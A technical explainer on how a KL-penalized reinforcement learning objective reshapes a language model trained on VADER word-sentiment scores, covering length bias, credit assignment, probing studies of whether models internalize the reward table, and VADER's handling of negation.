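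Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among several that tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited sampling. With the four-word table and a limit of 100 words, the highest-scoring text is "happy" repeated 100 times.

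### A factor for every word

When the reward is a sum over words, its exponential is a product over words. Marks and colleagues divided the VADER scores by 5 and set β to 0.5. Leaving aside the limits of −10 and +10 for the moment, each occurrence of a word with valence $V$ multiplies the weight of a text by

$$e^{V/(5\beta)} = e^{0.4V}.$$

| Word | VADER score | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| best | 3.2 | 3.60 |
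| great | 3.1 | 3.46 |
| good | 1.9 | 2.14 |
| okay | 0.9 | 1.43 |
| any unscored word | 0 | 1 |
| boring | −1.3 | 0.59 |
| bad | −2.5 | 0.37 |
| worst | −3.1 | 0.29 |

Training makes a text that uses "best" twice about 13 times as likely. A text with one "best" and one "worst" becomes only 1.04 times as likely, because the effects of the two words nearly cancel.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior belief about what text to expect, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the updated belief. Under this interpretation, a utility table counts every occurrence of a word as independent evidence. Four uses of "great" multiply a text's weight by 143, although a reader learns little from the fourth after seeing the first.

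The factors are never zero, so no finite score can reduce a word's probability to zero. "Worst", for example, keeps 29 per cent of its weight under these settings. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that the KL-penalized optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model does.

Suppose the model must fill in a single word, and the reference model gives "great" and "bad" a probability of 0.10 each and the unscored words a total of 0.80.

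| | Reference | Factor | Product | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.10 | 3.46 | 0.346 | 0.29 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.03 |
| unscored | 0.80 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.68 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.18 | 1 |

The products add up to 1.18, which is $Z$. The probability of "great" almost triples, and that of "bad" falls by two thirds. The probabilities of the unscored words fall by about 15 per cent, only because all the probabilities have to sum to 1.

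The average reward rises from 0.012 to 0.166. The KL divergence is 0.164 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so at β = 0.5 the KL penalty is 0.082 points, roughly half the gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the gain is exactly β times the sum of two divergences, the policy's from the reference model and the reference model's from the policy. Here, the gain is 0.5 × (0.164 + 0.144), or 0.154 points. No training method can gain more reward at the same KL divergence.

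### Why unscored words shift too

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token. The exponential of the logit is the token's weight, and the token's probability is proportional to that weight. Adding a constant $c$ to one logit therefore multiplies that token's weight by $e^c$. In the one-word example, adding 1.24 to the logit of "great" and subtracting 1 from the logit of "bad" produces the exact optimum without any training.

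The same shortcut works for longer texts if the reward is a sum over tokens and the reference model draws each token independently of the others. Under these assumptions, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal model also draws tokens independently and applies the same tilt at every position. An unclipped utility table meets the first condition if each scored word is one token, but no useful language model meets the second, because each token it writes depends on the ones before it.

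Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, drop the independence condition. They find an additional factor for what can follow. For a word $w$ after the text so far $s$, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(w \mid s) = \pi_0(w \mid s)\; e^{V(w)/(5\beta)}\; \frac{H(s,w)}{H(s)},$$

where $H$ is the average, over the reference model's continuations, of the exponentiated reward still to come. Their proof covers models that look back over a fixed number of tokens. *Advantage Matching* (2026) states a more general version in terms of "soft values", which are β times the logarithm of $H$.

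A small example shows what the extra factor does. Suppose the reference model starts half its reviews with "The cast was" and half with "The plot was", then adds one word. After "cast" it writes "great" with probability 0.30 and "bad" with probability 0.10. After "plot" these probabilities are reversed. Either way, it writes an unscored word with probability 0.60. The average weight of what follows is then 1.67 for "cast" and 1.06 for "plot", so the optimal model starts with "The cast was" 61 per cent of the time.

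The nouns' probabilities shifted even though neither noun is in the table. Adding a constant to the logits of "great" and "bad" would have left the nouns at 50 per cent each. A model trained on word scores may therefore change its subject as well as its adjectives, writing more about whatever reviewers tend to praise. A positive word's probability can also rise by less than the word's own factor if criticism usually follows it.

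Computing $H$ exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this sum is generally as intractable as $Z$, and that next-token models replace it with a learned approximation. This is the main argument for training the model instead of adjusting its logits by hand.

### The pull towards longer texts

If a text consists of 50 independent slots like the one in the example, the combined weight of all such texts is $Z^{50}$, about 4,300 times its original value. Dividing by the total cancels this factor if every text has 50 words, but if the model also determines where a text ends, the factor strongly affects how probability is divided among texts of different lengths.

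Suppose the reference model writes 10 words half the time and 50 words the other half. The reward multiplies the total weight of the 10-word texts by 5.3 and that of the 50-word texts by 4,300, so the optimal model writes 50 words 99.9 per cent of the time.

The reference model's words average only 0.012 points per slot in this example, so extra words add almost nothing to the score on average. Longer texts still benefit because each extra word is another chance to use a positive one, and tilting favors the texts that do. Even a reference model that uses negative words more often hardly reverses this effect. With "bad" at probability 0.20 and "great" at 0.05, $Z$ is 0.996 per slot, which gives almost no preference for shorter or longer texts.

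Without a limit on text length, there may be no best policy. Suppose the reference model stops after each word with the same fixed probability. If that probability is below about 15 per cent (an average length of more than six or seven words), the weights of longer texts grow faster than the texts become rare. $Z$ is then infinite, and any policy can be improved by making longer texts more likely.

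In practice, software imposes a maximum length. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write exactly 24 tokens in their style tasks, which rules out the effect. Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer*, the guide to a widely used training library, recommends deducting a fixed penalty from the score of any completion without an end-of-text token. With β at 0.5, a 1-point deduction divides the weight of such a completion by about 7.4, and 12 additional slots offset that. The penalty applies only to texts that reach the limit, so a model can avoid it by stopping just short.

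Replacing the sum with a mean nearly removes the effect of length, but it also nearly removes the effect of the table. The combined weight of all 50-word texts grows by 3 per cent and that of 10-word texts by 4 per cent. In a 50-word text, "great" contributes a factor of only $e^{1.24/50}$, or 1.025, so its probability rises only from 10 per cent to 10.2 per cent.

To restore the old factor in a 50-word text, the designer would have to divide β by 50. A single "great" in a 10-word text would then multiply that text's weight by about 490. The combined weight of all 10-word texts would grow by a factor of about $10^{17}$, compared with 4,300 for the 50-word texts, so the optimal model would almost always produce the short ones. Combining a mean score with a weak penalty therefore replaces the bias towards long texts with a much stronger bias towards short ones.

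### What the ceiling changes

Marks and colleagues' ceiling of +10 means that training can multiply a text's weight by at most $e^{20}$, or roughly 485 million. Fifteen uses of "best" add 9.6 points. The sixteenth reaches the ceiling after adding only 0.4, so it multiplies the weight by 2.2 instead of 3.6, and any more uses add nothing.

Among texts that reach the ceiling, the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions, since they all receive the same weight. More natural texts therefore stay more probable than less natural ones, and further praise doesn't change that. Surplus praise can, however, offset criticism. A text whose words add up to 12 points still earns the full 10 even if it includes "worst" three times. Similarly, once a text has reached the floor of −10, more negative words don't lower its reward.

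The ceiling also keeps $Z$ from exceeding $e^{20}$, so a best policy exists again even when length is unlimited. Training still favours longer texts until their scores approach the ceiling. In the slot example, the unclipped optimum earns 0.166 points per slot, so it would need about 60 slots to average 10 points.

The models in the VADER experiments ended up far below the ceiling. Marks and colleagues measured average rewards between 1.4 and 2.1 over 1,000 completions for each model after fine-tuning, so the ceiling probably had little influence on typical texts at that stage.

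### How close training comes to the optimum

The factors describe a target, and PPO need not reach it. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective gives a useful identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;=\; \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the best possible value, and the second is the shortfall. At β = 0.5, a policy that falls 0.1 points short is 0.2 nats from the optimum. That is a large distance for a single word, since the whole tilt in the example is only 0.164 nats, but a small one when spread over 50 words.

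Ziegler and colleagues measured this kind of shortfall by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by its exponentiated reward. They found a gap after training on two million continuations, and more training largely closed it. The estimate was impractical at larger KL divergences, presumably because the reference model almost never produces the texts that have most of the probability under the optimal policy.

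Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a more persistent gap on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. They tested PPO, GRPO (the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1) and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Despite an extensive search for good settings, all three methods earned substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum at every KL divergence tested. These experiments used learned reward models, and a word table might be easier to optimize. Even so, the factors in the table above are better read as an illustration than as a prediction of what PPO will produce.

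A much simpler method comes close to the limit. It draws $N$ texts from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Yang and colleagues proved that this best-of-$N$ method approaches the optimum for long texts when $N$ is the exponential of the KL divergence, assuming additive rewards and independent tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on recent ones. In the slot example, this $N$ is about 5 for a 10-word text and about 3,600 for a 50-word text. Scoring the samples with a table takes almost no computation, but the model still has to generate them all.

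β itself may also change during training. Marks and colleagues left most other settings at the defaults of TRL, the library they used. In a later version of that library, which an older edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes, the default is to adjust β continually so that the KL divergence stays near 6 nats. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* explains the mechanism: when the measured divergence is below the target, the controller lowers β and lets the model stray further, and when the divergence is above the target it raises β. The version of this rule that Ziegler and colleagues used changes β by at most 2 per cent per update.

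If the 2023 experiments ran with the same default, 0.5 was only the starting value of β. At that value, the slot example reaches 6 nats at about 37 words, so the controller would lower β if the texts were shorter. Lowering β to 0.25 would raise the factor for "best" from 3.6 to 13 and reduce the factor for "worst" from 0.29 to 0.08. Dividing the scores by 5 would also matter much less, because the controller would adjust β to offset the change. Khalifa and colleagues also fit the exponent, but they choose it so that a feature of the text reaches a target frequency.

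### Which words get the credit

The formula assigns each word its own factor, but training usually uses one score for the whole text. In a 50-slot text, "great" adds 0.62 points to the total, while the combined score of the other 49 slots has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. One text's score is therefore weak evidence about any one word, and a rare word appears in few texts.

PPO reduces the noise with its additional network, which estimates the value of a partial text. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this value as the expected final reward, given the text so far. In the earlier example, the value after "The cast was" is 0.136. Writing "great" raises it to 0.62, and the program can credit the 0.484 increase to that word as soon as it appears. "Bad" lowers the value by 0.636, and an unscored word lowers it by 0.136.

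Training assigns credit to the noun in the same way. Before the model chooses a noun, the expected score is 0.024. Choosing "cast" raises it by 0.112, and choosing "plot" lowers it by the same amount. This difference produces the shift towards "cast" during training.

All of this depends on how good the estimates are, and the network has to learn them from the same noisy totals. If its estimates reflect a word's effect only some tokens later, the word gets less credit. With Hugging Face's default settings, the credit falls by 5 per cent for each token of delay, so a delay of 14 tokens roughly halves it.

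With a utility table, the designer could avoid much of this noise by rewarding each word as the model writes it. The total reward and the optimum would stay the same, but words already written would no longer affect the credit for the next one. To preserve the ceiling on the total, the program would have to reward each word with the change it makes to the clipped running total. The standard trainer takes one number per text, so this needs custom code. It isn't possible with a learned reward model that scores only whole texts.

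A word's score directly affects training only if the model writes the word. At the optimum, even a word with a probability of one in a hundred million gets its full factor. But Ziegler and colleagues' main runs on the style tasks produced about 48 million tokens, so a word that rare would more likely than not never have appeared. Its probability could still change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1 and because words share the network's parameters. If the model represents "superb" much like "great", rewarding "great" may also raise the probability of "superb", whatever score the table gives "superb".

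The VADER experiments provide some evidence of this limit. Marks and colleagues estimated words' values from a fine-tuned model's internal activity, and the estimates were closer to the table for words that the model generated more often. This is expected if scores reach the model only through its own samples. However, frequent words are also the ones the model had learned best before fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show that sampling was the cause.

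## What a model retains of the table it was trained on

A fine-tuned model that earns more reward may have learned that "great" is worth 3.1 and "good" 1.9, or it may just have become more cheerful in general, without distinguishing praise words any better than before. Either change would raise its average score. To find out how much of the table a model had absorbed, Marks and colleagues examined its internal activity, using the VADER scores as the correct values. Their method changed considerably between their 2023 forum post and the version they presented at NeurIPS in 2024.

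### The first attempt

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because models tend to store several unrelated features in overlapping sets of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features out of several hundred. It is trained to reproduce the original activations accurately, with a penalty on the total strength of the features it uses. When few features are active at once, each is more likely to represent something a person can recognize.

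Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Training Objectives*, applied this to three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and to GPT-Neo-125m. They took the five layers whose parameters had changed most during fine-tuning and trained two autoencoders of different sizes on each, because a feature found by both was less likely to be an accident of one autoencoder's training. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of each shared feature, based on the words that activated it, and the researchers added up the absolute VADER scores of the words in the descriptions. They did the same for the models before fine-tuning.

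| Model | Feature descriptions, before | After | 100 completions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 61.2 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 137.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 59.2 | 80.2 | 103.1 | 172.1 |
| Pythia-410m | 59.4 | 89.4 | 108.5 | 212.0 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 101.2 | 111.0 | 104.3 | 115.1 |

The last two columns give the same kind of total for text the models wrote. Ranking the four models by percentage change gives the same order for their features as for their writing, with Pythia-70m first and GPT-Neo-125m last. This is some evidence that the features reflect the training. But because the totals use absolute scores, a feature for disgust adds as much as one for delight, and any emotional vocabulary raises the totals. The totals also depend on GPT-4's choice of words.

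The forum post also describes a run in which a neural sentiment classifier supplied the reward instead of the table. In the fine-tuned Pythia-70m, 21 of 50 feature descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the original model. Marks and colleagues warned that this comparison could not show that the model had internalized its reward. They also doubted that 13 of 50 features in a general-purpose model represent film opinions. All the sample texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 may have described a feature for negative sentiment as one for negative film reviews.

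### Predicting the score of each word

The later version replaced the word totals with a probe, a simple model that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations. This probe was a linear regression that multiplied each autoencoder feature by a fixed weight and added up the results to estimate the value of a single word. The researchers could compare that estimate directly with the table. They used Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, all fine-tuned on the clipped VADER sum. Pythia-70m has only six layers, so five of them cover almost the whole network.

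To create training examples for the probe, the researchers took film reviews containing a VADER word and replaced that word with a positive, a neutral and a negative one, as in "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They measured how far the activations for "great" and for "awful" lay from those for "okay". If the distances were 6 and 8, the training target would be +6 for "great" and −8 for "awful". The researchers trained the probe to predict such targets from a word's activations, then rescaled its predictions to the range of the reward.

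The probe's training labels marked words only as positive or negative, without the sizes of their VADER scores. The design assumes that a model places strongly scored words further from neutral words than it places weakly scored ones. That is plausible, but distance could also reflect a word's rarity or grammar.

### How closely the predictions match

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of words and checks whether the probe puts them in the same order as the table:

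$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A perfect match gives a correlation of 1, and random guessing gives about 0. If there are no ties, the correlation is easy to convert into the share of pairs in the right order.

| Model | Correlation | Pairs in right order | p-value | Positive words with right sign | Negative words with right sign |
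|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 52.1% | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 54.7% | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 51.2% | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Untrained probe | −0.037 | 48.2% | 0.55 | | |

Marks and colleagues call the result for Pythia-160m "strongly significant" and conclude that the probe can recover significant information about the lexicon for at least some models. The p-value of 0.014 means that a correlation this far from zero would arise by chance about 14 times in 1,000. This narrowly meets the usual corrected threshold for testing three models, which is 0.05 divided by three. However, significance is only evidence that the true correlation isn't zero. Someone who used this probe to decide which of two words the table scores higher would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

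The probe's estimates for some words are far off. For GPT-Neo-125m, it gives "precious" −0.81 when the table value is 2.7, and "great" 1.0 when the table value is 3.1. Rarity is unlikely to explain the error for "great", which is presumably common in film reviews.

The researchers suggest that a linear probe may be unable to recover such fine-grained rewards from five layers, even if the model has learned the lexicon well. They also suggest that the models may not have learned the finer differences, and note that the probe's errors on Pythia-160m were smaller for words the model generated more often. If the probe is too weak, a low correlation doesn't show how well the model learned the lexicon. Testing the probe on a model known to contain the scores, such as one trained directly to predict them, would help to decide between the two explanations.

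Neither explanation fits the high sign accuracy very well. In a set with equal numbers of positive and negative words, about half of all pairs contain one of each. With Pythia-160m's sign accuracy, those mixed pairs alone would produce a correlation of about 0.37, even if the probe ordered words of the same sign at random. The actual correlation is a quarter of that. An uneven set of words could explain the gap, but only if more than nine in ten had the same sign. The p-values suggest a more even mix, because the standard formula implies a test on roughly 300 words, about 130 of them negative. The sign accuracy and the correlation may therefore come from different sets of words or different predictions.

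Thirty published examples from GPT-Neo-125m have a rank correlation of about 0.5, far above the 0.023 for the model's full test. The paper presents them as random samples, but most form pairs of opposites, such as "friend" and "foe" or "won" and "lost". The probe gets the sign right for 28 of the 30, but it ranks the 16 positive words no better than chance. "Won" receives the highest prediction, 3.4, while "masterpiece" receives 1.3 against a true score of 3.1. These examples suggest that the probe separates good words from bad ones but captures little about how good or bad they are.

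The researchers tested this possibility on negative words alone, where getting the sign right can't raise the correlation. The correlations were 0.104 for Pythia-160m (p = 0.081), 0.097 for GPT-Neo-125m (p = 0.078) and 0.02 for Pythia-70m (p = 0.73). None is significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05, although Marks and colleagues described two of the three as significant in an earlier version of the appendix. The conference version leaves that sentence out. With so few words, a real but weak effect could easily miss the threshold, so the results don't rule out that the models learned something about how negative each word is.

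### Sentiment the model already had

Even a high correlation would not show where the information came from. A language model learns from ordinary text that "great" and "awful" appear in different contexts, and a probe can use that difference whether or not anyone has fine-tuned the model on VADER. VADER makes this problem worse because its scores record common opinion about words, which a model also learns from ordinary text.

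The baseline in the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning added the information that the probe recovered. It is a regression with random weights, which shows how a probe performs when it has learned nothing. Training the same probe on the original model would be a more useful comparison. If it recovered the table equally well there, fine-tuning would have added nothing that the probe could detect. The 2023 experiments compared each model with its original version, but the probe tests did not.

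Sign accuracy is especially hard to attribute to fine-tuning, because the plus and minus signs in the probe's training targets came from VADER. Accuracies of 76 to 92 per cent show that a linear formula can mostly separate the model's activations for positive words from those for negative words. The same is probably true of an untuned model.

Results from two other tasks in the same paper support this suspicion. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train some models to prefer helpful and harmless answers and others to prefer toxic ones. For these models, the probe only had to classify a text as rewarded or penalized. The researchers swapped the positive and negative examples for the toxic models, since their training rewarded toxicity. The probe was right at least 99.8 per cent of the time in all eight cases.

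Models trained towards opposite goals gave almost the same accuracy. One would expect this if every model already represented toxic and harmless text differently, and the swapped labels determined which class the probe treated as positive. The task was also easy. In GPT-Neo-125m, one direction accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the data and largely separated the two classes.

Fine-tuning a model on a scrambled table would give a cleaner test. The designer could shuffle the VADER scores at random, so that "carpet" might be worth 3.1 and "great" −2.5. The model couldn't learn these values from ordinary text, so if a probe could predict the scores of words left out of the probe's training, the fine-tuned model must have learned them from the reward. The test would be demanding, because the model would have to learn each word's score separately and couldn't rely on "superb" resembling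 "great".

### Removing the features

The researchers also tested whether the features they found affect what a model writes. GPT-4 judged from the descriptions which features were related to the fine-tuning task. Two of the researchers had checked the descriptions of Pythia-70m's features by answering 40 questions each. They picked GPT-4's description out of four options 67.5 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

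When the probe predicted a strongly positive value, the features GPT-4 had selected were active more often than the average feature. The rates were 19.0 against 9.1 per cent in Pythia-70m, 19.7 against 4.1 per cent in Pythia-160m and 13.9 against 4.2 per cent in GPT-Neo-125m. The two methods therefore partly agree on which features go with positive words, which makes it less likely that the probe relies on something unrelated to sentiment.

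Setting the selected features to zero during generation had a modest effect. Over 1,000 completions, the average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. Pythia-160m had both the largest drop, 13 per cent, and the best rank correlation, which fits the idea that its features encode more of the reward.

Removing features can also damage a model's writing in general, and the researchers report no comparison with removing the same number of unrelated features. A drop wouldn't prove that fine-tuning created the features either, because an untuned model must also represent sentiment somehow to write praise. The researchers acknowledge that autoencoders sometimes produce features that combine several of the model's own, or that the model doesn't use at all.

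### Recovering a reward from two models

If training reached the optimum under the KL penalty, the table could be read from the probabilities of the two models, without any probe. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z,$$

so the reward of a text is β times the logarithm of how much more likely training made it, plus a constant that is the same for every completion of a prompt. In the one-word example, training raised "great" from 0.10 to 0.29 and lowered "bad" from 0.10 to 0.03. Multiplying the logarithms by β and undoing the division by 5 puts "great" 5.6 points above "bad" (before rounding), exactly the gap between their VADER scores of 3.1 and −2.5. Anything both models already knew about sentiment cancels out.

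In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary fine-tuning on human-written examples teaches a model an implicit reward for every token, even though the training involves no explicit reward. They recover that reward by comparing the fine-tuned model with a baseline, token by token. Further training on the recovered reward improved the models on tests of following instructions, which shows that the reward is useful. But they had no true reward to compare it with, so they could not check whether its values are correct.

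Utility values estimated from one token at a time would need some correction. In the example of "The cast was" and "The plot was", comparing the probabilities directly would place "cast" about 1.1 VADER points above "plot", although the table contains neither word. Comparing whole texts avoids this because a text's total includes everything that follows each word.

The closest recent result uses whole texts. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, started from Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and used five existing reward models as the known rewards. To recover a reward, they showed a separate network five answers to the same prompt, one from the fine-tuned model and four from the original. The network gave each answer $y_i$ a score $R(y_i)$, and training raised the probability it assigned to the fine-tuned model's answer:

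$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(y_j)}}.$$

The best strategy in this guessing game is to score each answer by how much more likely fine-tuning made it, which is the quantity in the rearranged formula. The constant $Z$ is normally intractable, but it appears in every score for a prompt, so it cancels in the fraction. The method needs samples from both models but no access to their internal activity or to the original reward.

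The recovered rewards had Spearman rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones. Spearman correlations are usually higher than Kendall's for the same data, so the share of pairs in the right order is a fairer comparison. It was 84 to 88 per cent, against 55 for the best VADER model. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of answers to 0.89 with 50,000. Beigi and colleagues then trained a new model on each recovered reward. GPT-4, used as the judge, chose the new models' answers over those of the original fine-tuned model in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would be an even split.

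The experiments differ in too many ways for this to show that the VADER models had learned their table after all. The later model is far larger, and scoring a whole answer is easier than assigning a value to one word. The five reward models probably also reward some of the same qualities, such as clarity and helpfulness, which could account for part of the agreement. A stricter test would check whether each recovered reward matches its own reward model better than it matches the other four.

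Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy, so even a perfect copy of a model's behavior may not identify the reward behind it. In a word table, for example, raising every word's score by the same amount would not change the policy if all texts had the same number of words, and a word that neither model ever writes could have any score.

One can also avoid the problem by making the reward readable from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that contains a frozen autoencoder and computes the score as a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. The weights resemble a utility table with entries for features such as "ethical considerations" instead of single words, and a designer can change one weight without affecting texts in which that feature is inactive. Fine-tuning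 a language model on such a reward would be a harder test of interpretability methods than fine-tuning on VADER, because recognizing the features would require reading whole sentences, though the correct weights would again be known.

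## Where word scores misread a text: negation, irony and context

A model that learned every number in the VADER lexicon would still earn reward for some complaints and lose it for some compliments. "The food was not good" scores +1.9, because "good" is the only word in it with an entry. "Not bad, never boring" scores −2.5 − 1.3 = −3.8. The entries are reasonable, but adding them up leaves out the surrounding words, the writer's tone and the subject of the text, which all affect what "good" means.

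### Negation

A negation word applies to only part of a sentence, which linguists call its scope. In "The plot was not good but the cast was great", the scope of "not" includes "good" and ends before "great". In "I don't think the film is good", the scope of "don't" includes "good", five words later. A program has to find the scope before it can adjust any scores, which a bare lookup doesn't do.

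A lexicon can handle negation inside a word if the word has its own entry. *Sample usage for sentiment*, a page in the manual for the Python library NLTK, gives VADER's scores for several dozen test sentences, from which one can work out the entries for individual words. "Compelling" scores 0.9 and "uncompelling" −0.9. "Not compelling" means much the same as "uncompelling", but a simple word-by-word lookup gives it +0.9.

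The obvious fix, reversing the sign of every scored word in the negation's scope, can produce scores that are too strong. "Not great" would be worth −3.1, the same as "worst", although most people would take it as mild criticism. "Not horrible" would be worth +2.5, more than "good".

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, measured how negation changes people's judgments of sentiment. They collected ratings for 1,621 common positive and negative words and 1,586 phrases that combine such words with modifiers like "not", "might" and "very". Ten people judged each set of four terms by best-worst scaling, giving scores from −1 to 1. On average, a negator lowered a positive word's score by 0.93 and raised a negative word's score by 0.79. Reversing the sign of a word scored at 0.8 would move it by 1.6, so reversal overshoots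 badly for strong words. Shifting every word by a fixed amount doesn't fit the data either, because one negator can affect similar words very differently.

| Phrase | Word alone | Sign reversed | Lowered by 0.926 | People's score for the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never good | 0.556 | −0.556 | −0.370 | −0.542 |
| never easy | 0.598 | −0.598 | −0.328 | −0.112 |
| never better | 0.486 | −0.486 | −0.440 | 0.666 |

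Reversing the word's score is almost exactly right for "never good" but makes "never easy" far too negative. "Never better" is praise, and it is the only one of the 265 negated positive words in the comparison that people rated clearly higher than the word alone.

Negators also differ in strength. "Will not be" lowered positive words by 1.07 points on average and "never" by only 0.65, though these averages cover just nine and seven phrases. "Less" behaved much like a negator, with a drop of 0.84. Modal verbs also lowered scores, but by less, and the largest drop was 0.49, for "would have been". This makes sense because "It would have been good" usually implies that it wasn't, yet a table that scores words without context still gives the sentence the full 1.9 points.

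The smallest difference in sentiment that people could reliably perceive was about 0.07 points on this scale. Adding a modal verb makes a noticeable difference, but more than a third of the phrases with degree adverbs such as "very" and "fairly" didn't differ perceptibly from the plain word. Some adverbs strengthen certain words and weaken others, as when "certainly" strengthened "important" by 0.21 points but weakened "hope" by 0.31. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that a program should learn such effects from data because fixed rules cannot capture them well.

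### VADER's own rules

Hutto and Gilbert built fixed rules of this kind into the complete VADER program. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, gives the constants for the NLTK version. The examples below use raw scores, before the program converts the total to a value between −1 and 1.

| Cue | Adjustment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negator among the three words before | multiply by −0.74 | "not good": 1.9 becomes −1.41 |
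| Intensifier, such as "very" | move 0.293 away from zero | "very good": 1.9 becomes 2.19 |
| Dampener, such as "slightly" or "kind of" | move 0.293 towards zero | "kind of good": 1.9 becomes 1.61 |
| Capitals, if other words are in lower case | move 0.733 away from zero | "GOOD": 1.9 becomes 2.63 |
| "But" | halve scores before it, raise scores after it by half | "great, but the service is horrible": 0.6 becomes −2.2 |
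| Exclamation marks, up to four | move the total 0.292 away from zero for each | "good!": 1.9 becomes 2.19 |

An intensifier or dampener that stands two or three words away has slightly less effect than one right next to the scored word.

Several of these constants come from an experiment by Hutto and Gilbert. They started with 30 tweets, wrote six to ten versions of each that differed only in features such as capitals or punctuation, and mixed the resulting 200 tweets with 800 others. Thirty people rated them all. Capitals added 0.733 points to the average rating, a degree word 0.293 and a first exclamation mark 0.291. The published results include no figures for negation or "but", and the 50 per cent changes around "but" look like a rounded judgment.

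VADER's rules can correct a badly wrong score. One of NLTK's test sentences calls a plot good, "but the characters are uncompelling and the dialog is not great". The word scores alone add up to 1.9 − 0.9 + 3.1 = 4.1. The rules change the scores to 0.95 for "good", −1.35 for "uncompelling" and −3.44 for "not great", for a total of −3.84. VADER also handles "Warren Beatty has never been so entertaining" correctly, because its code treats "never so" and "never this" as emphasis.

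The NLTK code still misses other negations. Hutto and Gilbert report that checking the three preceding words catches nearly 90 per cent of the cases where negation changes the polarity. But in their own example, "The food here isn't really all that great", "isn't" is the fourth word before "great". The code therefore misses it, counts "really" as an intensifier, and scores "great" at +3.36.

The window also ignores punctuation. In "not bad, never boring", "never" reverses the score of "boring", and "not", three words before "boring", reverses it again. The total is 1.85 − 0.71 = 1.14. If "and" replaces the comma, "not" falls outside the window and the total rises to 2.81.

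VADER's list of negators also causes errors. It includes "despite", so in "one of the worst movies I've seen, despite good reviews" the word "good" counts as negative, although the reviews were good. It leaves out "no", which lowered the scores of positive words by 0.95 points in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data, about as much as "not". Mohammad's survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) lists "hardly" as a negation word, but VADER treats it as a mild dampener, so "hardly good" still scores 1.6. "Not only good" scores −1.41, which is worse than the 1.9 from looking up "good" alone.

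The multiplier of −0.74 is an improvement on a full reversal, but it can still overrate faint praise. "At least it isn't a horrible book" scores 0.431 on VADER's final scale, almost the same as "The book was good" at 0.440, although most people would read the second review as more favorable.

The NLTK code also misreads repeated words. For each word, it looks up the position where that word first occurs in the text and applies the rules there. In "The cast was not good but the ending was good", it therefore treats the second "good" as negated by the "not" before the first. The sentence scores −2.8, but would score about +2.1 if the code applied the same rules at the right positions. This error should be more common in longer texts. The rule for "but" also works poorly on long texts, because it splits the whole input at the first "but", even when a dozen sentences follow.

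The rules improved the accuracy of sorting texts into positive, neutral and negative by only about 2 per cent on average across the lexicons and classifiers that Hutto and Gilbert tried. Negated praise is probably not very common in ordinary text, so large errors in those sentences have little effect on overall accuracy.

Marks and colleagues used none of these rules, so "not good" received the same reward as "good" in their experiments. If they had used the complete program to assign rewards, the reward for "good" would have depended on nearby words, and they would have had no single correct number to compare with what the model had learned. The misreadings matter much more to anyone who wants the fine-tuned model to write positive reviews.

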